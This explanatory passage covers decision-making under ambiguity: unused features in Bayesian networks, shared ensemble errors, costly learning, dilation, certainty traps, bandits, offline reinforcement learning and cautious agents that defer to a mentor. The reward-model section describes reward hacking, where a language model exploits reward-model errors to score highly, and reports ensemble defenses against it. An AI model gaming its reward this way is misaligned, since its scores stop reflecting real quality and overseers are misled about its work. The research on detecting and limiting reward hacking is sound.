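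The researchers traced the problem to features that never vary in training. In a collection of handwritten digits, for example, the corner pixels are always black, with a brightness of zero. A network multiplies each pixel's brightness by a weight, so the weight on a corner pixel has no effect on the training predictions. Nothing can be learned about that weight from the data, so its posterior is the same as its prior. When noise later makes the corners bright, each network in the average multiplies that brightness by an essentially random weight. If a single network is trained with a penalty on large weights, the penalty shrinks these weights towards zero, so the noise affects that network much less.

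The random responses would cancel out on average in a linear model, but a network's later layers change signals in nonlinear ways. Suppose that 25 unused pixels each reach a brightness of 1 and that their weights are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Their weighted sum then has mean 0 and standard deviation 5. A common type of unit passes on positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero, so its average output is about 2. If the image's true signal is −1, adding the unit's output raises the average to about +1, which changes the sign of the average prediction.

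More training images of digits with black corners would not help. Izmailov and co-authors proposed a prior that keeps weights small in directions where the training images hardly vary. The prior improved results on many corrupted images, but it assumes that such features don't matter, which would be wrong if bright corners carried information after a shift.

### Errors that all the models share

An ensemble combines the predictions of several models, usually trained separately. Models trained from different random starting points can still make the same mistakes. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image classifier this way. On heavily pixelated images, the copies lost about 56 points of accuracy on average, far more than they differed from one another. An ensemble can average out the differences between copies, but most of this loss was common to all of them.

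Reward models have the same problem. Developers use human judgements to train a reward model that scores answers, then train a language model to get high scores. The language model may find answers that score well because of errors in the reward model, which is called reward hacking. Using several reward models can help if their errors differ. The invented scores below show when it does.

| Answer | True quality | Scores from five models | Average | Lowest |
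|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 6 | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Exploits one model's error | 3 | 12, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 6.4 | 5 |
| Exploits a shared error | 3 | 8, 8, 8, 8, 8 | 8 | 8 |

Ranking by average score wrongly puts the second answer above the first. Ranking by lowest score, which is the maxmin rule with the five models as the ambiguity set, avoids this mistake. Neither rule detects the problem with the third answer, and checking for disagreement wouldn't either, because all five models give it the same score. If the people who made the judgements tended to prefer longer answers regardless of quality, training on more of their judgements would strengthen that bias in all five models.

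Thomas Coste and co-authors reported in 2023 that cautious ways of combining reward models, such as taking the lowest score, greatly reduced reward hacking when a larger reward model stood in for human judgement. Later that year, Jacob Eisenstein and co-authors found that ensembles of reward models also reduced reward hacking. Ensembles whose members had separate pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text, did better than those whose members differed only in the final stage. Some forms of reward hacking survived in both kinds of ensemble because all the members made similar errors.

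Using models from different companies may help less than one would hope. Elliot Kim and co-authors compared more than 350 language models in 2025. On one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60 per cent of the time. If each had chosen at random among three wrong answers, they would have agreed a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies and used different architectures. Replacing an ensemble's models with better ones can therefore reduce mistakes but make the remaining ones harder to detect through disagreement.

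## Will a cautious learner gather the data that would reduce its ambiguity?

A robust rule penalises options with little data behind them, so it may steer a learner away from the observations that would reduce its ambiguity. This can happen when learners see only the results of what they choose, as many decision-makers do. A doctor learns how a patient responds to the drug she prescribed, but not how the same patient would have responded to another. An investor who holds one stock, by contrast, can still look up the prices of all the others.

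### Paying to learn about an urn

*Optimal Learning under Robustness and Time-Consistency* (Epstein and Ji, 2019) adds learning to Ellsberg's two-urn experiment. The known urn is half red and half blue. In the ambiguous urn, the share of red is either 1/2 + α or 1/2 − α, and the learner allows any probability from (1 − ε)/2 to (1 + ε)/2 that red is more common. A larger ε means more ambiguity, and at ε = 0 she is an ordinary Bayesian. A winning bet pays 1. Before betting, she can watch a signal with noise σ that drifts upwards if red is more common and downwards if blue is. Watching costs c per unit of time.

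Epstein and Ji prove that a maxmin chooser refuses to watch at all if and only if

l((1 + ε)/2) ≥ 2α³/(cσ²), where l(r) = 2 log(r/(1 − r)) − 1/r + 1/(1 − r).

When the right-hand side is small, this is roughly ε ≥ α³/(4cσ²). She refuses if her ambiguity is large compared with what she could gain from learning which colour is more common, given the signal's cost and noise.

In the numerical example, α is 1/8, σ is 1 and c is 0.01, which puts the cut-off for ε at 0.0488. Someone with ε = 0.05 bets on the known urn at once, while someone with ε = 0.04 watches for about 0.61 units of time on average. A Bayesian would watch for almost exactly as long, so in this example ambiguity hardly changes the amount of learning until ε reaches the cut-off and learning stops. Information is expensive here, since a signal two standard deviations from zero would typically take 256 units of time and cost more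 than the prize. If c were a tenth as large, the cut-off would rise to about 0.43.

Ambiguity discourages learning in two ways. The learner needs stronger evidence before she prefers the ambiguous urn to a bet with a known 1/2 chance of winning, so observing the signal briefly is unlikely to change her choice. She also assumes the worst case when predicting the signal. Whenever the evidence so far favours red, she forecasts the signal's next movement using the prior that most favours blue, so she expects the evidence for red to weaken.

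If she does watch, she never ends up betting on the known urn. She is sure that the ambiguous urn has a bias of exactly α in one direction or the other, so if the signal is back near zero after a long time, she concludes that it was mostly noise. She is then back where she started, so if watching was worthwhile at the start, it still is. Epstein and Ji expect this result to fail if she also thinks the ambiguous urn might be evenly mixed, because a signal that stays near zero would then be a reason to stop.

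The same model applies to a statistician who has a set of priors, must decide between two hypotheses and can pay for more data. If the two kinds of error are equally bad and every Bayesian with a prior in her set would stop and accept the same hypothesis, she should do so too. But even if all of them would go on sampling, it may still be best for her to stop.

### A test in the laboratory

In a draft paper, *Learning under Ambiguity when Information Acquisition is Costly*, Georgalos and Hey (2019) tested this theory on 114 people at the University of York. In each of 20 rounds, subjects chose a bag and a colour to bet on. One bag held 50 red and 50 blue tokens. The other held more of one colour, and subjects could pay by the second, for up to a minute, to watch a signal of which colour that was. One round, drawn at random, determined payment, and a correct bet in it paid £10 minus the cost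 of watching. Four groups faced different combinations of cost and bias towards one colour, and the signal was noisier where the bias was larger.

| Mix in the unknown bag, cost per second | Rounds with watching | Known bag chosen after watching | Average time watched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65:35, 2p | 64% | 20% | 9.7 s |
| 65:35, 4p | 67% | 19% | 14.9 s |
| 80:20, 2p | 53% | 9% | 17.8 s |
| 80:20, 4p | 71% | 9% | 14.5 s |

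Eleven subjects never watched the signal and 45 watched it in every round. When subjects didn't watch, they chose the known bag in 74 per cent of rounds, as the theory predicts. But they also chose it 14 per cent of the time after watching, which should never happen under the theory. A higher cost should also shorten the watching, but with the smaller bias it was associated with longer watching. Georgalos and Hey fitted a mixture of two models to the subjects who had watched and then bet on the unknown bag at least once. They classed 47 per cent as Bayesians and 53 per cent as following Epstein and Ji's model.

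People may have declined to watch for reasons other than ambiguity. A computer picked the majority colour at random in each round, so anyone who assumed even odds faced risk but no ambiguity. Impatience, or dislike of paying for an uncertain benefit, would also make people watch less.

### Free information that creates ambiguity

In Epstein and Ji's model, the only reason to refuse the signal is its cost, because the bet on the known urn is worth 1/2 whatever the signal shows. In other problems, a maxmin chooser may want to avoid even free information.

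Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and, independently, a second coin whose chance of heads, p, could be anything from 0 to 1. The learner sees neither result. Her probability that the fair coin landed heads is 1/2. She then hears that the two coins match. The chance of a match is 1/2 · p + 1/2 · (1 − p) = 1/2 whatever p is, so Bayes' rule gives

P(fair coin heads | match) = (1/2 · p)/(1/2) = p.

Her probability for the fair coin now ranges from 0 to 1. If she had heard that the coins differ, it would have been 1 − p, which has the same range. This effect, in which every possible result of an observation widens the range, is called dilation. Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman studied it in 1993.

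Dilation conflicts with a theorem that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967, that free information never lowers a Bayesian's expected utility. Write e for what she might observe and a for her options. Then

Σ_e P(e) · max over a of E[u(a) | e] ≥ max over a of E[u(a)].

The left side is the value of observing e before choosing. It can't be lower than the right side, because she could always ignore e and take the option that was best beforehand.

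Suppose the maxmin chooser can pay $40 for a ticket that pays $100 if the fair coin landed heads. Before hearing anything, she values the ticket at $50 and would buy it. After hearing either "match" or "differ", she values it at nothing and would refuse it. Knowing this in advance, she would pay up to $10 not to be told. Good's proof fails for her because she uses a different worst case after each message. She fears that p is 0 after "match" and 1 after "differ", although no single coin can have both values.

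She could avoid the loss by deciding beforehand to buy the ticket whatever she hears. This plan has an expected gain of $10 under every p. If she judges whole plans by their worst case over the original set, free information can never leave her worse off, because she can plan to ignore it. But the plan is hard to carry out, because once she hears the information, she values the ticket at zero.

Another reply is to change the initial set so that her plans and later choices agree. Epstein and Ji do this by adding every distribution that combines one prior's update after one message with another prior's update after a different message. For the two coins, the enlarged set includes a distribution in which the fair coin lands tails after both messages. She would therefore refuse the ticket from the start, so she no longer acts on her knowledge that the coin is fair.

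The philosopher James Joyce has defended dilation as a reasonable response to evidence whose bearing is unclear. Once the learner knows that the coins match, a bet on the fair coin is also a bet on the other coin, about which she knows nothing. A Bayesian would reply that she should have a probability distribution over p from the beginning. If the mean of p is 1/2, hearing "match" leaves her probability of heads on the fair coin at 1/2.

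More data about the second coin would also solve the problem. If many tosses narrowed p to between 0.45 and 0.55, hearing "match" would widen her range only to that interval. The convergence results therefore still hold when the learner is given the data, but a learner who chooses what to observe might decline some of it.

### Why the tested option looks safer

Suppose a gambler has 1,000 plays to divide between two machines, and each play pays 1 or nothing. Machine A has paid out on half of several thousand earlier plays. Nobody has tried machine B, whose chance of paying is fixed and, as far as the gambler knows, could be anything from 20 to 90 per cent. The true chance is 70 per cent.

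| Plan | Expected wins if B pays 20% | If 70% | If 90% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always play A | 500 | 500 | 500 | 400 |
| Always play B | 200 | 700 | 900 | 300 |
| Play B 50 times, then switch to A unless B paid more than half the time | 485 | 700 | 900 | 15 |

A learner using maxmin chooses the first plan, which gives up 200 wins on average. A longer horizon doesn't change that choice, because 50 plays of B mean 15 fewer wins in the worst case whether 1,000 plays remain or a million. A learner using minimax regret chooses the test, because never trying B could mean missing 400 wins. A Bayesian who considers every chance from 20 to 90 per cent equally likely expects B to win 55 per cent of the time and starts with it.

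If the gambler always plays A, they also never see a result that would make them reconsider. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium and Model Uncertainty* (Battigalli, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues, 2015) studies such situations in games. In a self-confirming equilibrium, each player's strategy is the best one given their beliefs, and those beliefs fit everything they observe when they use that strategy. The beliefs may still be wrong about strategies that nobody tries.

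In one of their games, a player can take a sure payoff, set here to 1.25, one of the values they allow, or guess whether an opponent from a large population will choose heads or tails. She can guess for low or high stakes, and in each case half of the opponents actually choose heads.

| Choice | Right guess | Wrong guess | True average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure payoff | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Low stakes | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
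| High stakes | 4 | 0 | 2 |

A Bayesian can guess whichever side she considers more likely, so she expects at least 2 from the high stakes and never settles on anything else. A maxmin chooser who always takes the sure payoff learns nothing about the opponents, so she keeps taking it for fear of a wrong guess in both games. A maxmin chooser who has played for low stakes for a long time has learned that they earn 1.5 on average, but she knows nothing about the high-stakes opponents and fears getting 0, so she keeps playing for low stakes.

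A less extreme dislike of ambiguity can have the same effect. Suppose the low-stakes player thinks that the high-stakes opponents either all choose heads or all choose tails, with equal odds. She uses a smooth rule that raises expected payoffs to the power 1/k before averaging them, where k = 1 means she is neutral towards ambiguity. The high stakes are worth 4/2^k to her, which is below 1.5 once k exceeds about 1.42.

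Battigalli and colleagues prove that, if players observe their own payoffs, every self-confirming equilibrium survives when ambiguity aversion increases, and new ones may appear. Long experience makes the value of the current strategy certain, so greater aversion lowers only the value of the alternatives. The trap disappears if players learn the same things whatever they do; for example, a gambler who could watch other people play machine B would not be stuck with A. The result also assumes that players cannot randomise. Tossing a fair coin to choose a side would guarantee an average of 2 from the high stakes.

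These players consider only the current round, but a player with some patience can still fall into the trap. In *Learning and Self-confirming Long-Run Biases* (Battigalli, Francetich and colleagues, 2017), the decision-maker plans ahead and can experiment deliberately. Unless she is infinitely patient, she ends up with an action that is best for a single round given her beliefs at that point. Those beliefs correctly predict what she observes under that action, but may be wrong about the others. This can happen to a Bayesian too, but the paper gives an example in which ambiguity aversion makes it more likely, and calls the result a "certainty trap".

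### Optimism in bandits

Computer scientists call the gambler's problem a multi-armed bandit. A common solution is optimism, which means playing the machine with the highest plausible payout rate. Suppose machine A has paid out on 500 of 1,000 plays and machine B on 4 of 10. The usual 95 per cent intervals for the payout rates are about 0.47 to 0.53 for A and 0.10 to 0.70 for B. An optimist compares the upper ends and plays B, while a pessimist compares the lower ends and plays A.

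The optimist tends to correct its mistakes. If B actually wins 40 per cent of the time, the upper end of B's range falls below A's after about 55 plays, and the optimist returns to A with about five fewer wins than if it had played A throughout. If the pessimist is wrong about B, it never finds out, because it makes no further plays of B.

With a fixed 95 per cent interval, an optimist could still give up on a good machine for ever after an unlucky start. The standard algorithm therefore slowly widens the interval of any machine that goes unplayed, so that the optimist eventually tries it again. In 2002, Peter Auer, Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi and Paul Fischer proved that the total loss from such a method grows only with the logarithm of the number of plays, if each machine's payout rate is fixed.

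### Pessimism with a fixed set of data

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent has to choose a policy using only records of past decisions. Optimism then loses its main advantage, since the agent can't gather new data to correct a mistake before it adopts the policy.

Suppose a hospital's records show that treatment A worked for 60 per cent of 9,000 patients, treatment B for 70 per cent of 100, and treatment C for both patients who received it. The ordinary decision is C, which has the highest observed success rate. A pessimist compares the lower ends of the 95 per cent intervals, which are about 0.59 for A, 0.61 for B and 0.16 for C, and chooses B. If only 20 patients had received B, with the same success rate, its lower end would be about 0.50 and the pessimist would choose A.

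How well pessimism works therefore depends on which actions the records cover. In 2021, Ying Jin, Zhuoran Yang and Zhaoran Wang proved that a pessimistic agent's shortfall from the best policy depends on how much uncertainty the data leave about the situations and actions that the best policy leads to. The records don't need to cover bad actions well. But if no patient had ever received B, records of another million patients on A would not help the agent learn how well B works, just as more records of the same kind could not reveal the outcomes of the clinic's lost patients.

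### A pessimist with a mentor

A cautious learner can leave the exploring to someone else. In Cohen and Hutter (2020), *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, an idealised agent can let a mentor choose its next action. The mentor may be a person or a policy known to be safe. The agent has a prior over a countable set of models of the world, including the true one. At each step, it takes the most probable models until their combined posterior probability exceeds β, then finds the policy with the best worst case across these models.

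The agent then draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor from its posteriors and calculates how well the mentor would do. If the mentor's value exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, the agent defers to the mentor. It also defers if every policy has a worst-case value of zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's own policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's, and that the probability of deferring goes to zero. The agent can learn that machine B is better if the mentor sometimes plays it, but if the mentor plays only A, the theorem guarantees no more than A's payout.

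The agent can improve on its mentor. In one example, heads earns 1 and tails earns 1/2, and the mentor chooses between them by tossing a fair coin. The agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time.

Their main safety result concerns events that have never happened. For an event E that is simple enough for the agent's models to detect, the probability that the agent ever causes E for the first time, without the mentor choosing the action, is at most

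(1 − β)/(c_E · w).

Here w is the prior probability of the true model. The proof uses a false model that agrees with the true one until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. c_E is the ratio of the false model's prior probability to w. Until E happens, both models give every observation the same probability, so the ratio of their posterior probabilities stays at c_E. If β is high enough, the false model stays in the ambiguity set, and any policy about to cause E has a worst-case value of zero. The protection works because the agent cannot learn that E is harmless without causing it or seeing the mentor cause it.

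With w = 0.1 and c_E = 0.01, limiting the probability to 1 per cent requires a β of 99.999 per cent. The theorem applies to good and bad events alike, so an agent this cautious would avoid being the first to use a new cure just as it would avoid a new disaster. The performance guarantees hold only in the limit, and Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that the agent is impractical to compute unless its set of models is very simple.

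### Learning which guarantees hold

An agent can also explore while remaining cautious about what it cannot learn. In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) let each hypothesis assign a set of distributions to every action, instead of a single distribution. For example, one hypothesis might be that machine B pays at least 60 per cent of the time on average, whatever has happened before. On each play, an opponent may choose any distribution in the set, and may react to the agent's earlier choices. Epstein and Schneider's changing urn fits this description, with one hypothesis for each colour of the coin ball.

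The agent's regret under a true hypothesis M after T rounds is

T · (max over a of min over P in M(a) of E_P[reward]) − expected total reward,

taken for the worst opponent that M allows. The first term is what the agent could have guaranteed itself by knowing M. Several hypotheses can be true at once, and an agent with low regret on all of them earns, on average, nearly the highest amount that any of them guarantees, or more. If it is true that B pays at least 60 per cent, such an agent can't keep playing A for 50. The agent is pessimistic within each hypothesis, but it has to find out which hypotheses hold. The maxmin gambler instead took the worst case across all of them and never tried B.

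The forecasting part of the method works like a prediction market. Each hypothesis has a bettor who bets against the market's forecasts whenever they fall outside that hypothesis's set. The total wealth stays constant, so forecasts can't keep contradicting a true hypothesis, because its bettor would end up with more than the total. Another bettor profits when the forecasts overstate rewards. The error is the sum of squared Hellinger distances, which lie between 0 and 1 in each round. With 1,000 hypotheses, the total error measured against a true one stays below about 10.6 with 95 per cent confidence, however many rounds there are. The agent then chooses actions that either earn close to what the surviving hypotheses guarantee or help to tell them apart.

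Appel and Kosoy call a problem learnable if some agent's regret over T rounds grows like T^p for some p below 1, so that the average regret per round goes to zero. They obtain regret that grows roughly like √T in two families of problems. The first is a robust form of bandit that *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) studied, where they reduce the bound's dependence on the number of dimensions from quadratic to linear. In the second, the agent acts over T episodes of several steps each, and the previous bound grew like T^(2/3). For a million episodes, √T is 1,000 and T^(2/3) is 10,000, leaving aside the other factors. Their algorithm for the second family is not computationally efficient, and they leave open whether an efficient one can achieve the same rate.

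The guarantee is also limited by which hypotheses are true. A hypothesis counts as true only if it holds after every possible history, including the agent's own experiments. If one play of machine B could break both machines for good, the hypothesis that A always pays half the time would be false, and an agent could have low regret after breaking them. Cohen and Hutter point out that such traps make regret bounds impossible in fully general environments.
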